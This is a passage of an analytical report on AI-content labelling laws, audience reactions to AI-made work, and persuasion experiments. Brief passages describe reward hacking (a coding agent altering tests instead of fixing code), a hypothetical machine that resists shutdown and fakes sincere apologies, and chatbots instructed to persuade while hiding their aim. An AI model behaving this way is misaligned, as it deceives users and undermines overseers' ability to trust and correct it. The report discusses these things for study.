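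This resembles the vase experiments, in which the penalty for an algorithm's design appeared for premium vases but not mass-market ones. But there is a more practical explanation for food. A photograph of a dish, unlike a generated picture, is some evidence of what the kitchen can produce, and someone paying extra has more to lose if the dish looks different from the picture.

In a survey by Baymard, a firm that researches online shops, a majority of American shoppers also said they felt less confident about buying a product when its photos appeared to be AI-generated. gen-ai.news' *AI-Generated Product Photos Are Putting Off Online Shoppers, Study Finds* (2026) suggests this is because shoppers use photos to judge texture, scale and colour. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing some shoppers that the AI image matches the product exactly. If the guarantee restored their confidence,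 the worry was practical; otherwise, authenticity would be a better explanation.

None of these studies measured sales. People's intentions may be a poor guide to what they buy, since readers in Abel's study rated a story lower when they thought AI had written it but paid and worked just as much to finish it. Most shoppers also see no label, and visitors to the consulting firm's homepage seldom mentioned AI unprompted. But a viral accusation like the one against Dior might do more harm than a small label, and no survey question reproduces one.

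A retailer could test the effect of labelling generated pictures by showing the label to a random half of its visitors. Nordqvist recommends measuring orders, complaints and returns. Returns matter because a flattering generated picture could raise orders and then disappoint customers.

### Certificates and false claims

If customers value AI work less, people who work without AI have a reason to say so. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors attest that a person wrote the text, and the Guild allows minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar.

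A certificate of this kind relies on the author's honesty. Certifiers can't watch a novel being written the way an organic food inspector can visit a farm, and inspecting the finished text can't settle whether the author used AI. When raters judged 30 texts that people had written without AI, they called only five of them purely human.

Makers can instead show their process. People in Sultana and colleagues' survey noticed videos of the work before any other sign of effort. Dior had published behind-the-scenes material from Chomet's studio, but Lingala reports that it did nothing to calm viewers' suspicions. A film of somebody drawing some of the frames can't show that software made none of the others.

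Dior could have made a narrower claim that was easier to defend, for example that animators drew the film and software filled in some of the frames between their drawings. But admitting even that much may put audiences off. In Raj and colleagues' study, readers marked down a story by a person using AI about as much as one by AI alone. If audiences react that way, admitting to a few automated frames hurts a film's reception nearly as much as admitting that the whole film was automated, and companies have a reason to make an absolute claim or say nothing.

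Lingala calls the resulting practice *humanwashing*, in which brands present themselves as human while using AI in the background to cut costs. She compares it with greenwashing, where exaggerated claims left customers sceptical of the word "sustainable" even though they still cared about the environment. If the same thing happens to "hand-drawn", honest animators will suffer much of the harm, because their claim sounds the same as the false one.

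### What the laws require

Certificates are voluntary, but governments have begun to require disclosure. The European Union, California and China all regulate AI labels, and they require different kinds. A *visible label* is a disclosure shown to the viewer. A *hidden mark* is information in the file, such as metadata or an invisible watermark, that software can read.

| | Visible label | Hidden mark | Start |
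|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed | AI-generated audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for hidden marks from older systems |
| California | An option for the user under the original law | AI-generated images, video and audio | 2 August 2026; revised 30 September 2026 |
| China | Content that could confuse the public | AI-generated content generally | 1 September 2025 |

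Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks in what the systems generate (European Commission, *Article 50*). Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

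The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, giving providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add the hidden marks. That grace period is now over. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rules exclude private, non-professional use and don't apply to content from before 2 August.

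The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated audio, images or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission's guidelines extend "existing" to things that could plausibly exist. Even so, the definition covers only content that could mislead people, and most of the works in the label experiments fall outside it. ChatGPT's poem about regret needs no visible label, because it is text that does not inform the public about a matter of public interest. An AI-made abstract painting would probably not need one either, if it doesn't resemble anything that exists.

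Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* explains a finer distinction for advertisers. An AI-generated picture of a product needs a label if it could mislead people about the real product, for instance by making it look better than it is. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape needs no label, as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. An AI-generated video of mice arguing about cheese doesn't need one either. These rules fit the practical worry about food and product photos much better than they fit a general preference for human makers.

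When a label is required, the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for one that includes the letters "AI", placed in the content itself where practicable. Videos should carry it at the start and, where possible, at intervals. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical can disclose their use of AI more discreetly. Bird & Bird notes that purely commercial content can't use this lighter rule, though some advertisements may qualify as creative works.

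Dior's film shows that the law covers little of the market dispute. Few viewers would mistake a cartoon for a recording of real events, so the film probably isn't a deepfake, however the studio made it. If the claim "all hand-drawn" was false, rules against misleading advertising seem more relevant than Article 50. Article 50 does raise a version of the interpolation problem, because systems that only assist with standard editing don't have to mark their output, and someone has to decide when filling in frames stops being assistance.

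California relies more on hidden marks. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and initially applied to publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly users (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026)). According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, providers had to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, give users the option of adding a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether the provider's system had made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts separately, so a provider that ignored one duty for a year could owe about $1.8 million.

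Within weeks the legislature changed the law. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed the million-user threshold and narrowed the exemption for media and entertainment (Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026)). The August version of the bill also dropped the optional visible label and replaced the detection tool with a tool for verifying disclosures. Even under the original law, users could choose to leave a picture without a visible label.

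Later phases should make the hidden information easier to see. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, says that large platforms will have to let users inspect it from 1 January, and that from 2028 qualifying cameras and other recording devices will add information about the origin of what they record. A photographer could then offer evidence that a picture came from a camera, instead of having to prove that AI wasn't involved.

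China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content go furthest in involving platforms. Services must add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public, such as cloned voices and swapped faces. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must then check uploads and tell users whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. The "suspected" category is a risk for human artists because platforms could apply it to their work, just as viewers already suspect bland illustrations of being AI-generated.

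### Do people want labels, and why?

In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could do so themselves. In a survey that Lingala cites, 61 percent of Americans said that several times a week they come across content they can't identify as AI or human.

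People can want to know whether AI was used without wanting a law that requires disclosure. They also may not reward those who disclose it. In the news experiment, most readers preferred the detailed disclosure, but that disclosure lowered subscriptions.

The Pew question also doesn't measure why people want labels. They might want to avoid scams, check news more carefully or support working artists, or they might find AI pictures empty. The Harris figures are more informative about motive, since respondents said AI ads felt less authentic, but Harris did not ask whether that feeling was why they trusted the ads less. Eriksson and colleagues' five qualities help to predict which uses of AI people accept, but not why someone would vote for a labelling law.

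Lawmakers have been clearer about their reasons, and most of those reasons concern deception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, lists nonconsensual deepfake pornography, scams and targeted political disinformation. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says that the EU's requirements reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). A right to know could apply even where nobody suffers harm, which is closer to an authenticity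 intuition, but she added that it matters especially when content can shape public debate.

A survey could measure the public's motives by adapting the test for consequence insensitivity. Researchers could ask people who want labels whether they would still want them on AI pictures that were accurate, harmless and fairly paid for. They could also ask each respondent about one of two laws, chosen at random, covering either fake news footage or wallpaper designs. If support for the wallpaper law was still high, fear of deception could not be the main reason.

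### Which demands authenticity could explain

Labelling is only one of the things people ask governments and institutions to do about AI. Concern for authenticity plausibly motivates some of their other demands but is unlikely to motivate the rest.

| Demand | How authenticity could explain it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI work | People value a work partly for its maker | Fear of scams and false news |
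| Rights over one's likeness | A copy of a person isn't that person | Consent, privacy, lost income |
| Human-only awards | A prize honours somebody's achievement | Protecting jobs and status |
| Limits on training | Weakly: copying artists' work may feel like stealing part of them | Payment and consent, or fear of powerful systems |
| Safety tests | Hardly at all | Fear of accidents and misuse |
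| Bans on superintelligence | Hardly at all, except as a feeling that it is unnatural | Fear of losing control |

Human-only awards are the clearest case. In 2023 the Recording Academy ruled that only human creators are eligible for Grammys. A listener may enjoy an AI song as much as the winner and still think that the program has achieved nothing that deserves a trophy. This objection is Dutton's point about performance, and it doesn't depend on the song being dangerous.

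The reasons for likeness rights are more mixed. The European Union's amendment also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, from 2 December 2026. Authenticity can't be the whole reason for the ban, because publishing a real intimate photograph without consent would also wrong the person. A label wouldn't solve the problem either, since a clearly marked fake can still humiliate someone.

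"Limits on training" covers two largely unrelated demands. An illustrator may want companies to stop training on their pictures without permission, while someone worried about catastrophe may want a limit on how powerful a system a company can train. An illustrator with a fair licence might not object to a much larger model, and the person worried about catastrophe might not care whether it was trained on illustrations.

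Safety rules depend on what a system can do and how well its maker controls it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws on AI audits that California enacted in September 2026. They set criteria for independent verification organisations and will require auditors to register by 2029. The laws regulate who may check AI companies' compliance with state law, and none of their provisions depend on whether a person or a machine made a given work. OpenAI supported them and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Such rules seem unlikely to be a response to complaints that AI-written poems are soulless.

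Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can also depend on evidence in a way that authenticity intuitions usually don't. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. People who hold to the first condition would change their minds if the evidence changed, whereas a collector who wants the real moon rock has no similar condition for accepting a replica.

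These reasons could support each demand, but individual supporters may have others. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes a single general attitude toward AI, which could lead people to support a demand for a different reason. Someone who loathes AI art might back safety tests because they restrict AI companies, without having thought about accidents. A poll showing that the same people want both labels and safety tests therefore wouldn't show that they want them for the same reason.

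### When hiding pays

Labels work only if makers use them, and the AI disclosure penalty gives makers a reason not to. Suppose that a company has used AI in an advertisement. If the loss from disclosing it is *D*, the chance of discovery is *p* and the loss on discovery is *E*, a company that cares only about these losses will disclose when

*D* < *p* × *E*.

Suppose a company loses 6 points if it discloses its use of AI, which is near the average 6.2 percent drop in Raj and colleagues' experiments, and 20 points if it hides that use and is found out, because people also feel deceived. With a 25 percent chance of discovery, hiding leads to an average loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, so the company does better by hiding. It would switch to disclosure if the chance of discovery rose above 30 percent.

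A regulator can remove the incentive to hide AI use by fining those who are discovered. If the chance of discovery stays at 25 percent, a fine worth more than 4 points is enough, because it raises the total loss on discovery above 24 points and the expected loss above the 6-point disclosure penalty (0.25 × 24 = 6). A smaller disclosure penalty would also work. If audiences distinguished light AI use from heavy use, and the penalty for a short note about interpolation fell from 6 points to 2, disclosure would be the better choice even without a fine.

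Hidden marks make discovery more likely because anyone with the right tool can check a file. They work best against people who haven't thought about hiding their use of AI. TechInformed notes that metadata can be removed from a file, although newer methods add an invisible watermark or digital fingerprint that helps software recover the metadata. California originally required each provider's detection tool to recognise only that provider's output, so a clean result would not rule out another company's generator.

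The effect of a fine also depends on who pays it. In the EU, an advertiser that uses an unlabeled deepfake can be fined, which raises *E* for the party that decides whether to hide the AI use. California's $5,000 penalties fall on AI providers and, later, on platforms and device makers. They make discovery more likely but add little to what an advertiser loses when its AI use is discovered. The EU requires no visible label on an AI-written novel or an AI cartoon, so public anger is still most of the deterrent for those works.

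A large brand risks more by hiding AI use than the figures for a single advertisement suggest. Suppose it runs ten campaigns, each with a 25 percent chance of discovery. If it discloses AI use in all ten, it loses 60 points. If it hides AI use and each discovery damages only that campaign, it loses 50 points on average. But the chance of at least one discovery is 94 percent, and if a single discovery took 20 points from every campaign, the brand would lose about 189 on average. Evidence on whether damage spreads is split. Wang and colleagues found that it mostly stayed with the labeled article, while Schilke and Reimann found that it reached the brand. A seller who expects to trade under another name next month has much less reason to worry about damage to its brand.

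Falsely claiming that the work is human-made is riskier than saying nothing. If "hand-drawn" adds 2 points but raises the loss on discovery from 20 to 30, then at a 25 percent chance of discovery the false claim adds 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points to the expected loss, which is more than it gains. At a 15 percent chance, it adds only 1.5 points, so the claim is worth making. Weak enforcement therefore encourages false certificates as well as silence.

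Stronger enforcement through public suspicion, however, would also punish some makers who never used AI, because viewers who guess from bland style or odd hands will sometimes accuse the wrong people. Those makers would suffer part of *E* without having hidden anything, and they couldn't avoid it by disclosing.

Labelling also changes what people assume about unlabelled content. If AI made 400 of 1,000 online pictures and none are labelled, a picture chosen at random has a 40 percent chance of being AI-made. If companies label half of the AI pictures, 200 of the 800 unlabelled pictures are AI-made, or 25 percent. If they label 90 percent, the share falls to about 6 percent. Viewers are therefore right to trust unlabelled pictures more as labelling spreads, but they would be wrong to assume that people made all 800 unlabelled pictures when only half of the AI pictures are labelled.

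Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when fact-check warnings appeared on some false headlines, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. They called this the *implied truth effect*. The EU's rules could easily have a similar effect on beliefs about human authorship, because they allow many AI works to go unlabeled. A viewer who sees an "AI" label on a fake celebrity endorsement may assume that the unlabeled cartoon after it was drawn by hand.

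The survey that Lingala cites suggests the opposite, since Americans in it defaulted to "this is fake" six times as often as to "this is real". But people may not read as sceptically as they say they do. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, readers who learned nothing about how Alex wrote the email judged Alex as if no chatbot could have been involved. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers could randomly vary the share of labeled pictures in a feed and ask viewers whether a person or an AI made the unlabeled ones.

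If the implied effect is real, hiding AI use becomes more attractive as more companies disclose it. Suppose people look less closely at unlabeled work once labels are common, and the chance of discovery falls from 25 to 15 percent. A company that hides its AI use then loses 3 points on average instead of 5, while one that discloses it still loses 6. Companies that keep hiding it benefit from the trust that honest companies have built, unless regulators check unlabeled work as well as labeled work.

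## Do authenticity intuitions track danger from AI?

Lawmakers who require labels on AI work are mostly concerned about deception, but many people who want labels may just feel that the work is fake. If that feeling also pointed to harmful systems, governments would have reason to treat it as a warning. An authenticity intuition *tracks danger* if it is stronger the more dangerous an AI system is. A smoke alarm tracks fire in this sense even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off, but an alarm that sounded at random would not, even if it happened to sound during a fire.

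Whether unease about AI tracks danger is a separate question from whether people are right to value human origin for its own sake. A collector who wants a real moon rock doesn't believe that a replica would hurt anyone. Similarly, someone can prefer poems by people, and evidence that AI poems are harmless wouldn't make that preference a mistake. Conversely, someone who snobbishly deletes every email that sounds machine-written may have poor reasons for doing so but still avoid a lot of scams.

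### A weak signal

Suppose that AI has 100 uses and 20 of them are harmful. People feel uneasy about 12 of the harmful uses, but also about 32 of the 80 harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes unease | 12 | 32 | 44 | 27% |
| Causes no unease | 8 | 48 | 56 | 14% |
| All uses | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

Of the uses that cause unease, 27 percent are harmful, compared with 20 percent of all uses. Unease is a weak signal because 60 percent of harmful uses cause it and 40 percent of harmless ones do too. It therefore multiplies the odds of harm by only 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. In the example of the grateful friend, a handwritten letter multiplied the odds by ten.

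A government that banned all 44 uses that make people uneasy would stop 12 harmful uses and 32 harmless ones, and would miss eight harmful uses. Banning 44 uses at random would stop about nine harmful ones, so following the unease stops about three more. Unease is more useful to an inspector who has time to examine 44 uses, because examining a harmless use does much less damage than banning it.

The table also counts all harmful uses equally. If the 12 that cause unease each do one unit of damage and the eight that don't each do ten, those eight cause 80 of the 92 units. It therefore matters a great deal whether people feel uneasy about the worst uses.

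### Where unease could point to real harm

One reason to expect some signal from authenticity intuitions is that effort is hard to fake, whether in a job application or a handwritten letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to effort as a signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it.

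Before language models became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers' preference for tailored proposals made sense because workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more and were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, workers had put less effort into the better-tailored ones.

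Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, but employers were almost as well off as before because the lower wages roughly made up for the weaker workers.

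An employer who feels uneasy about AI-written applications is therefore responding to a real loss. But the feeling is a poor guide to who is harmed. Able workers who still spend an hour on a proposal suffer too, because employers can no longer tell their proposals from the others. The loss also doesn't depend on how dangerous the AI system is. A fairly simple writing tool can make proposals uninformative, and a far more powerful model couldn't make them any less informative.

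Hidden origin is a better candidate for a warning sign, because impersonation depends on it. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice gets money only if the parent believes the daughter is calling. A parent who cares about who is really speaking has a reason to hang up and call the daughter's own number, which would stop the fraud.

But this works because the parent checks, not because the call feels wrong. Victims don't notice a successful fraud, so people mostly feel uneasy about clumsy fakes. They also feel uneasy about genuine things, since people are poor at guessing whether a person or an AI made something. Caring about something's true origin is good protection against impersonation, but waiting for it to feel inauthentic is not.

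The third possible link is responsibility. A signature on a diagnosis identifies someone to complain to, and a missing author can mean that nobody will answer for mistakes. The five-quality model of acceptability treats reduced accountability as separate from unnaturalness. This makes sense because a chatbot's poem and an automated decision to stop someone's benefits may both lack a human author, but accountability matters much more for the decision.

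If people treated a missing author as a sign of danger, they should be especially alarmed when a machine causes harm that nobody decided on. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023), a review of experiments, reports mixed evidence. People blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But when a driver and a semi-autonomous car both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blame the driver most. People also feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they don't suspect the algorithm of intent.

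That last result is the opposite of what a warning sign should produce. The victim of a biased algorithm may have more trouble finding somebody to hold responsible than the victim of a biased manager, yet the missing author seems to calm people down. (Some of those who face discrimination may also have a sensible reason to prefer the machine, since they know what the human alternative is like.)

Overreaction can also do harm. In a German survey that Bonnefon and colleagues describe, people expected human experts to be wrong in 20 to 30 percent of their predictions about credit default or reoffending, but they required a machine to be wrong in fewer than 10 percent. A machine with half the experts' supposed error rate could still fall short of that standard. If the same standard kept a good cancer-detection program out of hospitals, some patients would die unnecessarily.

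### Harmless fakes and dangerous systems that seem fine

Many of the reactions in the label experiments were to things that pose no apparent danger. A poem about regret doesn't hurt its reader, whoever wrote it, but readers still enjoyed it less when it was labeled as ChatGPT's. AI art does harm illustrators, who lose work to it, but that harm depends on what buyers choose, not on whether the picture feels fake. An illustrator loses the same commission even if everybody takes the AI picture for human work.

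The dangers that worry AI safety researchers often don't involve a finished work that people might find inauthentic because a machine made it. In *reward hacking*, a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, as when a coding agent alters the tests instead of fixing the program. In a cyberattack, someone could use an AI system to find a way into a hospital's network. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop a system.

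The expression account suggests that this gap is systematic. Kreuzbauer and colleagues found that people care about a maker's expression in symbolic objects, and much less in functional ones. Computer code, network access and long-term plans are almost purely functional, so the account predicts that people will feel the least inauthenticity about some of the AI abilities that could do the most damage.

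Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes an argument that an AI system could be dangerous without seeming so. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, a machine's intelligence places almost no limit on what its goals can be, so a more intelligent machine need not be kinder. Many different goals would also give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Such a machine could write a sincere-sounding apology whenever that served its goals.

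Myers and Everett wanted to know whether people assume that a more intelligent machine is also more moral. In two of their nine studies, 694 people first rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that rapidly raised either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral but also more dangerous.

People do notice that greater ability brings danger, but greater ability also makes a system seem to have better values. This could weaken any discomfort people feel because it seems to have no values. That is an extrapolation, since Myers and Everett measured perceived morality, not authenticity. They also note that today's more capable models do tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this to deliberate safety training. If so, people who infer good values from intelligence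 would be roughly right about those models but wrong about a capable model released without that training.

Perceived authenticity can change while the danger stays the same. Reading about the famous scientist behind the AI agent Cyrill made its work seem more authentic but did not change Cyrill's error rate in reading X-rays.

### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

Persuasion is a good test of whether authenticity intuitions protect people, because researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions. Changing someone's mind isn't always harmful, but a chatbot that does it well gives anyone with bad intentions the same ability.

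AI's power to persuade is considerable. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for a British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare.

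| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the two sides within one experiment, while the other rows pool several. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

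The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

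Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The faster AI was more persuasive than the slower, briefer version, even though it seemed less human by 7.5 points out of 100. But among people whom the researchers surveyed again, usually ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

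Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so these experiments can't show whether knowing would have made them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and hide that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label based on the European Union's design for AI-generated content, but by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label together with the chatbot's aim and instructions.

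The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one that saw no notice, 98 or 99 percent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that reminding people doesn't protect them, but it didn't test whether they would have been even easier to persuade if they had believed they were talking to a person.

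In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed participants policy messages and varied whether a label attributed the message to an AI or a human. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 points on average. Although 94.6 percent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

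This is surprising given Altay and Gilardi's finding that an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate and less worth sharing. Perhaps this is because readers have to take a headline on trust, while a policy message gives reasons they can weigh. If so, an AI label lowers trust when people have little else to judge by, which isn't the case when a chatbot supplies 37 claims in a conversation.

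People are better protected when they learn that a chatbot may have been prompted to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,208 Americans, some of whom received a brief warning that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's beliefs by about 48 percent and did not significantly reduce their general trust in generative AI.

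Warnings don't always work. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 participants in all, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. In one version, shoppers were explicitly warned that the chatbot would promote some products, which also carried a "Sponsored" label, but this was not enough to make the persuasion obvious to them. The researchers suggest that shoppers learned something about the product from the label, but not about how the chatbot was arguing. That would fit Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, since their notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, but it would not explain why Orchinik and Rand's short general warning also worked. Shopping may differ from politics, where people are readier to argue back.

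In ordinary use, a chatbot's hidden aim has had much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everybody knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment hid only the chatbot's aim.

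The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued its case moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40 percent of the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. More mentions didn't seem to increase the effect, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

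Compared with people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, these participants were slightly more likely to say that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to recommend it. The open argument raised the same perception by 1.55 standard deviations, about 12 times as much, and was about ten times as persuasive. The comparison is rough, because one group rated a service after weeks of use and the other rated a single conversation. Still, this perception is the closest thing in this research to an impression that tracks an AI system's influence, and it concerns what the chatbot was trying to do rather than whether a person was speaking. It didn't prevent the influence, since the people who noticed most also changed their minds most.

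Velez and colleagues' result doesn't show that covert persuasion is safe. They changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained, while a company could train a model to persuade. But a company that tried harder to persuade users would also be easier to catch, because outside auditors could compare the chatbot's answers to the same questions over time, even if no user felt that anything was wrong.

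### Three arguments about trusting a gut reaction

The evidence so far suggests that unease about AI's origin is a weak guide to danger. Some philosophers would reply that a strong gut reaction deserves trust even when nobody can give reasons for it. Kass (1998) made the best-known case for this in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, which argued for a ban on human cloning.

Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But in crucial cases, he thinks repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He says hardly anyone can give an argument that matches their horror at cannibalism or at incest between consenting adults, and nobody thinks the horror is suspect for that reason. Kass puts cloning in the same category and denies that people are repelled by it because it is strange. He concludes that widespread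 horror is evidence that something is wrong, and that those who call it superstition must prove their case.

The best reply is that Kass gives no way to identify the crucial cases in advance. He mentions in vitro fertilisation among the practices people have got used to. Someone horrified by test-tube babies in the 1970s and by cloning in the 1990s would have had much the same feeling both times, and most people now think the first reaction was mistaken.

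Kass could answer that repugnance only determines who has to argue first. He also gives reasons against cloning, for example that it would be an experiment on a child who can't consent, when scientists had needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb. This modest version of his view is reasonable because it treats a gut reaction as a reason to look closer, which is also the best use for the weak signal in the invented example.

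Kass's argument offers less support for treating unease about AI as a danger signal. He appeals to a horror that nearly everyone shares, whereas only 8 percent of the Americans in Verasight's survey called AI extremely immoral. More importantly, he says that the ethics of cloning is mainly about what it means to have a child, and that weighing harms and benefits can't settle it. If a similar wisdom lies behind people's discomfort with AI poems, it concerns what poetry is for. It may justify wanting human poets, but it doesn't predict which AI systems will hurt people.

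The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a less flattering explanation of such reactions. He argues that people rely on *moral heuristics*, simple rules that usually work well but sometimes lead to serious mistakes. On his account, Kass's horror at cloning comes largely from the rule "don't play God". A related rule, "don't tamper with nature", seems to affect how people judge risk. They overestimate the cancer risk from pesticides and underestimate the risk from natural substances, and they prefer natural water to processed water that is chemically identical. This preference for natural water is close to an authenticity intuition, and it clearly doesn't track danger.

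Trusting such a rule can make people less safe. In one experiment that Sunstein discusses, people chose between two cars. Drivers of the first had a 2 percent chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although it was almost twice as dangerous. They apparently couldn't accept a safety device that could itself kill them. Patients may make a similar mistake with medical AI. Bonnefon and colleagues report that some prefer human doctors because they expect AI to overlook what is unique about them, without considering how well doctors notice it.

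Sunstein (2005) argues that people can identify errors like these without taking sides in contentious moral disputes. Ritov gives the best reply in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), accepting that a moral rule may begin as an automatic feeling but arguing that people then keep it deliberately. A rule someone has thought about and decided to live by is not a faulty mental shortcut, even if it sometimes leads to worse results.

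Ritov's reply defends someone who avoids AI art on principle and knows that it is harmless, but not a driver who wants to survive a crash and picks the more dangerous car. Sunstein's account is therefore a stronger criticism of people who claim that their unease reveals danger, because facts about harm can show that they are wrong.

A third argument concerns where people's values come from. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution has strongly shaped what people value. This is a problem for *realists*, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. If evolution's influence had nothing to do with truths about what is good or bad, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values matched them. If realists say instead that evolution helped our ancestors to perceive moral truth, Street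 answers that a better scientific explanation is that certain attitudes helped them to survive and have children, whether or not those attitudes were true.

Street thinks antirealists escape the dilemma because they hold that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. An antirealist can say both that human authorship matters because people, on reflection, care about it, and that evolution is why they care.

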